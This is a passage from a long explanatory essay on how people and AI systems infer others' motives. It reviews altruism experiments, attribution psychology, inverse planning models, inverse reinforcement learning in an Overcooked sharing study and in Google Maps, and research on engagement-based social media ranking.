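Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer got a very different result in 2013, when they took the dictator game to bus stops in Las Vegas. A stranger gave someone waiting there $20 in casino chips while another man stood nearby. In one version, the stranger mentioned that the chips could be shared with the other man, and in a second he did not. The recipients in these two versions did not know it was an experiment, and none of them shared. In a third version, people knew they were taking part in a study, and many more shared.

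Robert Kurzban, whose experiment with Houser had replaced players with computers, discussed this result in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* He considered how much of dictators' giving happens because they know they are in an experiment. He wrote that the result suggests "all of it", but warned against making too much of one study.

Guido Biele, a reader of Decision Science News (2013), objected that the two situations are not equivalent. In a laboratory, the experimenter introduces another participant, so sharing is an obvious possibility. The man at the bus stop was just a bystander, and hardly anyone shares a windfall with a bystander. The man also had no apparent need of the money, so refusing to share with him is weak evidence of how people would treat someone in need.

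Stoop (2013) found no such gap between the laboratory and ordinary life. He sent people in a Dutch city transparent envelopes of cash that seemed to have reached them by mistake, and they behaved as generously as students in the laboratory. One difference between the two field studies is that the cash in the envelopes belonged to someone else, while the chips had been given to the person at the bus stop. The same difference could explain why so many people returned wallets. Flage found that dictators also leave recipients more when the recipients start with the money.

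### Asking people what they care about

Asking people what they value is much quicker than handing in thousands of wallets. In *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations*, Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues combined answers from 904,516 people in more than 100 countries. Most of the answers came from the long-running European Social Survey and World Values Survey.

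In both surveys, people rated how much various values mattered to them on a six-point scale. Values such as helping others averaged 4.87 in the European survey and 4.60 in the world survey, compared with 3.75 and 3.64 for values such as success and wealth. The first kind scored higher in all 39 countries in the European survey and clearly higher in 75 of 78 countries in the world survey, with no clear difference in Algeria, Pakistan and Tunisia. In a smaller set of 22 samples, people cared more about having a good effect on others than about being remembered.

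Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that the vast majority of the people surveyed said they performed acts of altruism out of interest in others' well-being. But the surveys included no questions about why people had helped anyone. The researchers compared average ratings of general values, which do not show how many individuals put others first. Some of the items counted as altruistic were also not about helping people, such as looking after the environment in the world survey, and personal growth and sometimes physical health in a separate set of studies on life goals.

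People may also exaggerate how much they care. DellaVigna and colleagues asked Chicago residents how much they had given in the past year in response to appeals from employers, friends and others outside the usual channels. The average was $2,063, but capping each answer at $1,000 lowered it to $295, because a few people had reported very large sums. Those sums may have been errors or boasts.

Bae and colleagues reply that a wish to look good cannot fully explain their results. Their samples included people who had donated a kidney or part of their liver to a stranger, and "effective altruists", who give much of their income to charities they consider especially effective. The gap between wanting to help others and wanting to be remembered was about twice as large in these two groups as in the average sample. If everyone had given the most flattering answers, ordinary people should have scored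 about the same as these groups.

People who had made large sacrifices answered differently, which is good evidence that the questions measure something real. It is weaker evidence that most people care more about others than about themselves. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the donors would still score higher than the rest, but the gap between how much ordinary people say they care about others and about themselves could be mostly exaggeration. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret, because people in some countries may find ambition more respectable and admit to it more readily.

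Even sincere answers can be wrong, as Kant warned. People sometimes make up a reason for their own behaviour without realising it, which psychologists call "confabulation". A woman who gave $5 because she could not face refusing may later remember giving it to help the children. Making the survey anonymous would not help, because she is not trying to deceive anyone.

One way to check the survey answers is to compare them with the wallet results. According to Ethics Unwrapped, people in Switzerland and Norway were the most honest with the wallets and people in China and Morocco the least. In the world survey, the gap between caring and self-interested values was 1.5 points in Switzerland and 1.8 in Norway, well above the overall gap of just under 1 point. But the gaps in China and Morocco were close to the overall figure, so the survey answers would not have been enough to identify them as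 places where few people return wallets. Four countries are too few to establish much.

Both the surveys and the experiments suggest that many people care about more than their own gain. Employees returned more wallets when the owner needed a key, and most of the Pittsburgh students gave as though it mattered how many books the child received. But the surveys mainly compared caring with wealth, success, pleasure and fame, and other motives, such as wanting to escape an awkward moment, best explain the small gifts in Chicago. A householder who gives $5 for that reason could still truthfully rate helping others above all four.

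## How people read each other's motives

People judge one another's motives without running experiments. A colleague who sees a woman put ten pounds in a collecting box may immediately form an opinion about why she did it. Psychologists have studied how people form such opinions, and sometimes whether the opinions are right.

People attribute motives even to moving cardboard shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, while the other 33 wrote about living things, usually people. In a typical account, a man is expecting a girl, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and the first man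 then follows her into a room and frightens her.

Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, mean, quarrelsome or something similar. They disagreed more about why the triangles fought. Eleven blamed the large triangle's character, while half the group thought two men were fighting over a woman. Two thought the other shapes had provoked the large triangle by teasing it. But even women who gave the large triangle a reason to be angry nearly always described it as a bully.

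### Essays written to order

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris tested more directly whether observers allow enough for circumstances. In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. Some read that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the exam question had required that side. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). In a second experiment, the essay was presented as the opening speech of a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the speaker choose.

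| | Argued for Castro | Argued against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Exam essay, author chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam essay, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech, speaker chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 |

The students' scores for writers assigned to opposite sides differed by 21 points for the essays and 18 for the speeches. The scores should have been the same if the assignment fully explained what the writers wrote. Correspondence bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour even when the situation could explain it.

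The students in the debate experiment had noticed that the side was assigned. Those who read an assigned speech for Castro rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students had to write a speech for an assigned side before reading one, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

Jones and Harris were cautious about calling the result irrational, because an author who has to defend Castro still chooses which arguments to use, and someone who argues well may have thought about them before. In a third experiment, on racial segregation, they reduced this freedom by giving the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The speech still strongly affected what listeners thought he believed. Jones and Harris concluded that observers consider circumstances but probably give them too little weight.

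Some students may also have relied on their own opinions when judging the speaker's. Among seven students who read an assigned speech for Castro without first writing one, their own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with the attitudes they attributed to the speaker. Seven people are too few to establish much, and the correlation disappeared among students who had first written a speech for Castro.

### Reasoning backwards from a plan

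To judge whether observers give circumstances too little weight, we need an account of how much they *should* give. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed one that also describes how people reason. In their example, a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer might think she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand.

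On their account, the observer begins by assuming that people choose efficient ways to get what they want, given their beliefs, and make occasional errors. For each goal the woman might have, the observer works out how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. The observer then combines this with how plausible each goal was beforehand, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation).

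The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. IRL uses the same kind of reasoning to estimate rewards, but here it is a theory of how ordinary people think.

The rule explains why costly help is better evidence of concern than cheap help. Suppose Fran's neighbour needs a heavy box carried upstairs. An observer thinks it equally likely that Fran cares about her neighbour, in which case getting the box upstairs is worth 4 to her, or that she is indifferent, in which case it is worth 0. Carrying it up one flight costs her 1 in effort, and carrying it up several flights costs her 4. If *v* is what helping is worth to her and *c* is what it costs, noisy rationality gives

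P(she helps) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*c* − *v*)).

| What Fran does | Chance if she cares | Chance if she is indifferent | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, at a cost of 1 | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| Helps, at a cost of 4 | 50% | 2% | 97% |
| Refuses, at a cost of 1 | 5% | 73% | 6% |
| Refuses, at a cost of 4 | 50% | 98% | 34% |
| Helps, at a cost of 1, for a tip worth 3 | 99.8% | 88% | 53% |

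In the first row, the observer divides 95 by the sum of 95 and 27 to get a 78 per cent probability that Fran cares. When the effort rises to 4, an indifferent person would almost never help, so if Fran helps, the probability rises to 97 per cent. Refusing to carry the box up one flight is strong evidence that she doesn't care, but refusing to carry it up several is much weaker evidence.

The last row shows how circumstances should affect the inference. An indifferent person would probably carry the box for a good tip, so the observer learns almost nothing from Fran's help. An observer who ignores the tip will put the probability at 78 per cent instead of 53. The Duke students seemed to make the same kind of mistake about assigned essays.

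The answer also depends on which motives the observer considers. Suppose we add a third, that Fran wants to impress her neighbour, and that this is also worth 4 to her. If all three motives start out equally likely and Fran carries the box up several flights, the observer can almost rule out indifference. But concern and the wish to impress each end up with a probability of 49 per cent, because both would lead her to behave the same way however much effort helping takes.

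### How closely the model matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested their account with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien and, in the first experiment, that it was heading for one of three marked places. Participants considered routes the alien had not taken. When it walked round a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to place B, they thought B was less likely to be its goal than when the wall was solid.

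The researchers compared people's judgements with the predictions of several versions of the model, and with those of a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the judgements.

| Task | Participants | Best version of the model | Its correlation | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the goal during the journey | 16 | The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.96 |
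| Guess an earlier goal, looking back | 16 | The goal can change | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Predict a route from a new starting point | 23 | There can be a stop on the way | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the simple rule did almost as well as the model, and a small set of trials produced most of the difference. The third task distinguished the two much better. Participants who had seen an alien make the same detour from several starting points expected it to do so again. However, the version of the model that allowed goals to change also scored only 0.54 on this task. The model therefore fits very well once the researchers have chosen the right kind of goal for the task, but people somehow choose it themselves.

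These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's answers, not how often people were right about the aliens. Participants also knew from the instructions that the dot had intentions, whereas Heider and Simmel's first group had to assume this themselves.

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended this approach from places to costs and rewards. They proposed that people, including young children, assume others act when the expected reward exceeds the cost, and use this "naive utility calculus" to work out what someone wants and can do. In an experiment published in 2015, toddlers saw two characters, one better at the task than the other, refuse to help. The toddlers preferred the more competent character but judged the less competent one to be nicer. This matches the prediction from the table about Fran, since refusing easy help is stronger evidence of indifference than refusing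 difficult help.

*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, applies inverse planning to two characters at once. Its model treats a helper as someone whose own reward goes up when the other character gets what it wants, and a hinderer as someone whose reward goes down. This definition of a helper is close to preference altruism.

### Whether the students were biased

Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, used Bayes' rule to re-examine the essay experiments. An assigned essay is uninformative about its author only if two conditions hold: the instructor assigned sides without regard to students' beliefs, and the assignment affects authors equally whatever their attitudes. Earlier research had found that readers reject the second condition. They expect a reluctant author to write a half-hearted essay.

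Jennings represents this expectation with a simple formula. If *a* is the author's attitude, *p* is the position the author has to defend and *s* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1, the expected position of the essay is

*a* × (1 − *s*) + *p* × *s*.

Suppose an instructor asks for an essay strongly in favour (+2), and the pressure is ½. An author with an attitude of −2 should write a neutral essay (0), and an author with an attitude of +2 should write one at +2. A reader who believes this and sees an essay at +2 has good reason to think its author meant it.

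The model reproduces the pattern Jones and Harris found, given plausible assumptions about how few Americans supported Castro. It also closely fitted the average judgements of 127 students in a new experiment. The students' reasoning was therefore consistent with their beliefs about how people write under pressure, but those beliefs seem to be wrong. Jennings cites research in which people wrote essays to order and also reported their real attitudes. Readers' estimates of those attitudes were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed. If this is right, warning readers to reason more carefully would not help much, because they need to learn how easily people can argue for views they don't hold.

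### Infants and the hill

Some assumptions about other people's motives may appear very early in life. Liu (2021) reviews evidence that infants in their first year represent other people's goals, physical limits and effort, although it is unclear whether they combine these into a single theory. Liu and Spelke (2016) ask whether infants' earliest understanding of others rests on assuming that people avoid unnecessary effort. In a 2017 experiment, Shari Liu, Elizabeth Spelke and two colleagues showed ten-month-olds a character that would jump a higher barrier to reach one target than it would to reach another. The infants looked longer when the character later chose the target it had worked less hard to reach, as if this surprised them.

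A more famous experiment, in J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), tested whether infants like those who help. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. Offered the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer.

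Infants might reach for the helper without having judged what it did. The climber bounced when it got to the top, and *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) notes that infants may simply have liked the character they associated with this apparent happiness. In one study, infants could be led to prefer the hinderer if the climber bounced after being pushed down instead. Hamlin (2015) replied that infants need to see what the climber is trying to do, and that they prefer the helper when the climber keeps looking at the top of the hill.

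After other laboratories got mixed results, a group of 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together under the name ManyBabies 4. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reported in 2024 that they tested 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, as we would expect if they had chosen at random. In a comparison version where the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56 per cent preferred the one that pushed it upwards, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

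The original result came from 28 infants, so the new study is much stronger evidence about this experiment. The laboratories had to exclude almost half the infants they tested, but they had registered their plan in advance. An infant could understand what both characters were doing and have no preference between them, so the result doesn't show that infants cannot recognise help. It does make the hill experiment an unreliable basis for arguing that people are born liking kindness.

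### How accurate adults are

Because researchers can rarely check a judgement about someone's motive, some test predictions of what the person will do. For a 2012 paper, Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed observers clips from a television game show whose final round was a prisoner's dilemma. The observers estimated the probability that each player would cooperate. On average, their estimates were 7 percentage points higher for players who went on to cooperate than for those who defected.

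This is only slightly better than guessing. An observer with this average gap might put the chance of cooperating at 54 per cent for players who cooperated and 47 per cent for those who defected. Observers correctly expected more cooperation from women than from men, and from players who volunteered a promise than from other players. But even a correct prediction would not show why a player cooperated.

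People also seem to expect others to be more self-interested than they are. In 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that students overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. People similarly overestimated how much others' opinions of a policy would depend on whether it benefited them. The blood study compared predictions with what students said they were willing to do, and some students may have exaggerated their generosity. But the public made a similar mistake about real behaviour when predicting how money in a lost wallet would affect whether people returned it.

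Miller and Ratner's student participants gave too much weight to a cash incentive, whereas readers of the assigned essays showed the correspondence bias, giving too little weight to outside pressure. The different tasks may explain this apparent conflict. The readers were explaining an act they had seen, while the students were predicting one they had not seen and may have relied on a general belief that money motivates people.

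Observers can also judge mixed motives more harshly than plainly selfish ones. In a 2014 paper, George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. People thought worse of him if he volunteered at a homeless shelter than if he helped at a coffee shop, even though only the shelter work benefits anyone in need. Newman and Cain found the same pattern with businesses that profited from charitable work.

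An observer using Bayes' rule has a reason not to praise this man, since he would probably have gone wherever the woman worked, but no obvious reason to think him less caring than the man in the coffee shop. Newman and Cain's explanation is that people compare the volunteer with someone who helps for purely charitable reasons, but don't make this comparison when no charity is involved. Participants judged a company that gave away part of its profits less harshly when the researchers reminded them that it could have given nothing.

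### Learning to dislike an unfair advantage

Observers may do better when they get feedback. Psychologists tested this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject a small share but seldom reject an unfairly large one.

In two online experiments, each with 200 Americans, participants accepted or rejected offers on behalf of another player, the "teacher". After each decision, they learned what the teacher would have preferred. Participants whose teacher disliked unfair offers in either direction gradually learned to reject offers that gave the teacher too much. A model in which participants estimated the teacher's general dislike of inequality fitted their choices better than one in which they learned the right response to each offer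 separately.

In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most unequal offers, but those with this teacher still learned to reject offers that gave the teacher 90 per cent of the money. They had apparently inferred a preference that they could apply to new cases. The experimenters had programmed the teacher's answers, so in this case the inference could be compared with a known preference. In the model, the dislike of having too much is called "guilt", although the same answers would fit other motives.

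Participants also took on some of the preference. In the first experiment, those who had learned from this teacher became more likely to reject offers that gave them an unfairly large share of the money. In the second, the same change for the most unequal offers was too small to be statistically reliable.

### When agreement is evidence

This kind of learning suggests one reason observers who agree might also be right. If people pick up preferences from those around them, they become more alike, and judging a neighbour by oneself becomes more accurate. Applying a principle of charity, by assuming that others share our values, will therefore often work among people who grew up together, even if nobody has tested the assumption.

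Agreement adds little evidence when observers share the same source of error. If a thousand readers all underestimate how easily a debater can defend a view he rejects, averaging their guesses about his attitude reduces random error but not the bias they share. The women who watched Heider and Simmel's film agreed almost unanimously about the large triangle's character, although a triangle has no character. Their agreement came from the film and from what they already believed about people who chase and hit others. When the researchers ran the film backwards for 44 other women, most still saw human actions, but they told widely varying stories, including one about a prisoner escaping his executioner and another about parents fighting over a child.

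Agreement between observers is more useful when they have different assumptions or when their earlier judgements have been tested and held up. Observers who predict cooperation can find out they were wrong and correct themselves. Someone who decides that a donor was only showing off usually gets no such correction, and may judge the next donor by the same assumption.

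## AI systems that infer values from behaviour

The designers of an AI system have to build many of their assumptions into a program, where other people can examine them, whereas an onlooker who sees a woman give to a collecting box may not notice the assumptions he makes about her. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build a system that learns altruistic values by observation. They recorded people playing a video game and used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate how much the players valued helping someone else. They define altruistic behaviour as benefiting others even when doing so leaves oneself worse off, which is close to behavioural altruism.

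### Sharing onions

The researchers adapted Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen. Each player controls a chef who puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl and delivers the soup for ten points. Two chefs work in separate halves of the kitchen for 60 seconds and keep separate scores. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a counter between the two halves. This saves the other chef a long walk, but it takes time and earns the giver no points.

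The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more concerned with group welfare, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more. In the first round, every participant played on the left. The partner on the right was a computer program, though the participants did not know this. It called for help with an exclamation mark on the screen each time it passed the counter empty-handed.

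Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) larger than the averages. By these figures, group membership accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing, so it is a poor predictor of how generous a player will be. The measure also depends on cooking skill. A player who delivers one soup and shares one onion scores 1, while a player who delivers four soups and shares two onions scores 0.5.

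The participants then played a round on the right, where half of them had a partner who shared onions and half had a partner who never did. When they returned to the left for a third round, those who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute of receiving help therefore made about as much difference as the gap between the two groups, so the game does not measure a value that stays fixed between rounds.

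### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues trained their AI agents, programs that control a chef, only on the first round. They divided each person's play into short sequences that began when the player picked up an onion and ended when they put it in the pot or on the shared counter. This gave them 2,958 sequences, of which 476 ended in sharing.

A small neural network turned 18 numbers describing the state of the kitchen into a reward. The researchers trained an agent to earn as much of this reward as possible and compared the states it visited with the states people had visited. They adjusted the network to give more reward to the states that people visited more often than the agent did, and repeated the process. They did this separately for the White and the Latino participants. For comparison, they trained one agent only on sequences that ended in sharing and another only on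 sequences that ended in cooking.

| Agent trained on | Reward for onions in its own pot | Reward when the other chef has an onion |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking sequences only | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Sharing sequences only | 1 | 1 |

The rewards match the behaviour of the two groups, but Oliveira and colleagues accept that a program that copied each group would also have shared at the right rate. Any advantage of inferring rewards over copying would appear only in new situations.

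The 18 numbers limited what the agents could learn. They gave the chef's direction and its position relative to the onions, the stove and the shared counter. They also recorded whether the chef was on the direct path to the stove with an onion, and whether there were onions in its hands, in the pot, on the counter or with the other chef. The researchers chose the list by hand and refined it based on the training results. They left out the calls for help, the scores and the time remaining.

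Suppose three players each share an onion. One wants her partner to do well, one finds the exclamation marks hard to ignore, and one thinks it unfair to be so far ahead. Sharing raises the estimated reward for the other chef having an onion in all three cases, because none of the 18 numbers could represent an exclamation mark or a score. The researchers had decided in advance what the numbers would represent, so any reason for sharing would appear as a preference for the other chef having onions.

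They acknowledge that they measured behaviour and did not ask about beliefs or intentions. Participants also gave up very little by sharing. Those recruited through the main platform received two dollars for about ten minutes, and nobody's pay depended on how many soups they delivered. The partner was a program, so the shared onions benefited no one. Most participants presumably believed that they were helping a person, but in the public goods experiments in Lausanne, many people also gave to partners they knew to be computers.

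Gender is another difficulty in calling the difference cultural. Men shared more than women in the first round, and women made up 78 per cent of the White group but only 52 per cent of the Latino group. The Latino participants still shared more after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics. However, the agents learned from each group's play without this adjustment, so some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may be due to gender.

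### Six new kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned rewards in six rearranged kitchens without further training. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. In all six, the agent trained on Latino participants assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the other agent did, so the rewards still distinguished the two agents in new layouts. The participants had played only in the original kitchen, so nobody knows whether they would have behaved as the agents did in the rearranged ones.

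The researchers then moved the agents to a task about money. One agent starts with 5 units and a poorer one starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, each loses 1 unit, or occasionally 2, to expenses. Every few steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit. It loses a point whenever its own balance reaches zero.

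To apply the rewards from the kitchen, the researchers had to choose by hand what would stand in for the onions. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". The second choice is debatable because the original list also included whether the agent itself was holding an onion, which seems closer to having money than an onion already cooking does.

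After this translation, the agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants. Both agents earned 1 point per step for having money themselves, but the first earned 0.27 when the poorer agent had money and the second earned only 0.08. This made the result close to inevitable, because an agent that gains more when the other has money will risk more of its own to help. The task therefore confirms that the two numbers have the expected effect, but it doesn't show that people who share onions also give away money.

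The researchers did not give people the donation task, though they recommend doing so. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving custom. If a description can change how generous people are with the same money, we should not assume that generosity with onions carries over to donations.

Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account of it that a company could use this approach to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it there. That would need much better evidence than one game can supply. Oliveira and colleagues point out that a system that learns from a community's behaviour could also learn its prejudices. They propose filters to prevent this, but somebody has to decide what to filter, which they cannot do just by observing the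 community.

### Inferring mistakes along with preferences

The IRL method used for the onion game assumes noisy rationality, so it treats people's mistakes as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had earlier tried to infer systematic mistakes along with preferences in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model may correctly predict when this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

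They concentrated on false beliefs and on a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1 and the delay is measured in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind and takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

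Suppose Grace would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route, which passes the shop, and goes into the shop once she is close to the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive because she did not foresee that she would change her mind. Helen has the same tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who allowed only for random errors would find both routes puzzling.

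The researchers' program uses Bayes' rule to compare many possible people, as the inverse planning models of human observers do. Each possible person has her own tastes, beliefs and level of impatience, and may be naive about her impatience, aware of it or free of it. If the program is given only Helen's long walk, the possibilities also include that she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop on that road was closed.

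In one test, the program's data showed the same person eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once, by the long route. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. Without allowing for impatience, it would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support, since the true figure could be half. In other tests, people given the single trips often explained them by temptation or false beliefs, and the program ranked the same kinds of explanation highest.

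The only standard was what human judges thought, as in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, and the researchers listed finding a better standard as a priority. They gave the program only a few kinds of error to consider, which avoided the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann later described. The program could not conclude that Helen hated the café and was trying, very incompetently, to avoid it, because that kind of error was not included.

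### Route preferences in Google Maps

Inferring preferences works much better when the observer already knows the goal. Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), used IRL to learn which routes drivers prefer. The learned rewards had to reflect how drivers trade off time, distance, road type and other considerations. The training data contained 110 million trips by people using the app for navigation, and the largest model had 360 million parameters. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of.

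The company's previous best hand-made rule chose the fastest route after adding penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For car journeys worldwide, it exactly matched the driver's route about 43 per cent of the time. The learned rewards raised this to 50 per cent, a relative improvement of about 16 per cent. For scooters and other two-wheelers in the cities tested, exact matches rose from 45 to 56 per cent of trips, a relative improvement of about 24 per cent.

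Even the best model failed to predict the exact route about half the time, but a wrong prediction often shares most of its roads with the route the driver took. The assumptions of IRL are also reasonable for this task. The destination is known, most drivers want to get there easily, and an occasional wrong turn makes little difference among millions of trips. The researchers still had to decide what counts as sensible driving. They removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which would exclude many lost drivers and perhaps some people driving for pleasure.

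A navigation app can give good directions without knowing why drivers choose a route. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for it. That reward corrects the map's error rather than representing something drivers value about the road. The app's directions are good as long as the gate stays open. If someone locked it, the app would keep sending drivers there until new trips or a corrected map changed the learned reward.

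Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what drivers want. Another possible source of error is that people with navigation switched on are usually following directions, so some of the behaviour the system observes may result from the app's own earlier advice. This matters little if drivers ignore bad advice, but it matters more in systems that choose nearly everything a person sees.

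### Potato chips and long visits

Social media companies rank posts and videos largely by predicting what each user will click on, share or keep watching, in effect treating these actions as revealed preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If it had contained salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

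Their model describes a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose Grace opens a video app. A video that she values is worth *v* to her reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she spent it elsewhere. After each one there is a probability *q* that she still gets something out of watching, and after that the videos are worth nothing to her. But each video also has a probability *p* of tempting her straight into the next one, whether or not she wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected length of her visit, in videos, is

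1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net value of the visit to her reflective side is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the videos she is glad to watch, and the second covers those she watches only because she can't stop. Let *v* be 2 and *W* be 1.

| The app offers | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net value to Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original videos | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
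| Videos that stay worthwhile for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of Grace's visits. The first also doubles what she gets from them, while the second leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app. A company that measures only the length of her visits cannot tell the two changes apart. If *p* rises any further, Grace can expect to lose by opening the app, so she stops using it and deletes her account. Until then, the company sees her visits getting longer.

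The model assumes that the company wants to make Grace happy, so the harm comes entirely from misinterpreting her behaviour. An independent programmer who built a tool to reorder the videos for her benefit, using only the same data, would make the same mistake. The videos that tempt Grace most may also be ones she is glad to have seen, so more watching is not always a bad sign. The company needs to learn what kind of videos it has, and even a small amount of other evidence can help.

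Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective side is the real Grace, which the length of her visits could never support. Most people would probably agree with them about potato chips, but it is less obvious that a person's plans always deserve more weight than her impulses. Someone who resolves to spend every evening on self-improvement may be better off when she gives in and watches a comedy.

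### What Twitter users said they wanted

To find out whether such a gap exists on a real platform, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

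Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts it chose were much angrier. Its choices as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. An observer relying on time spent would therefore have concluded that people wanted what the algorithm gave them.

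Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 posts each user had seen according to the user's own answers. The new top ten contained less anger and fewer attacks on the user's own political side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before.

This complicates any plan to rely on what people say instead of what they do. Users may have answered sincerely and still have wanted something that makes political conflict worse. The researchers found one promising compromise by putting the least hostile post first when a user rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. The rule rests on a judgement about what is good for public debate, which came from neither clicks nor survey answers.

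The study is limited because its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and because the new ranking had only 20 posts to choose from, which might include no civil posts from the other side. Companies already use some survey answers in their rankings. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that doing so can make users more likely to return, which suggests that people's behaviour over a longer period sometimes fits what they say better than what they click.

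### Language models as observers of people

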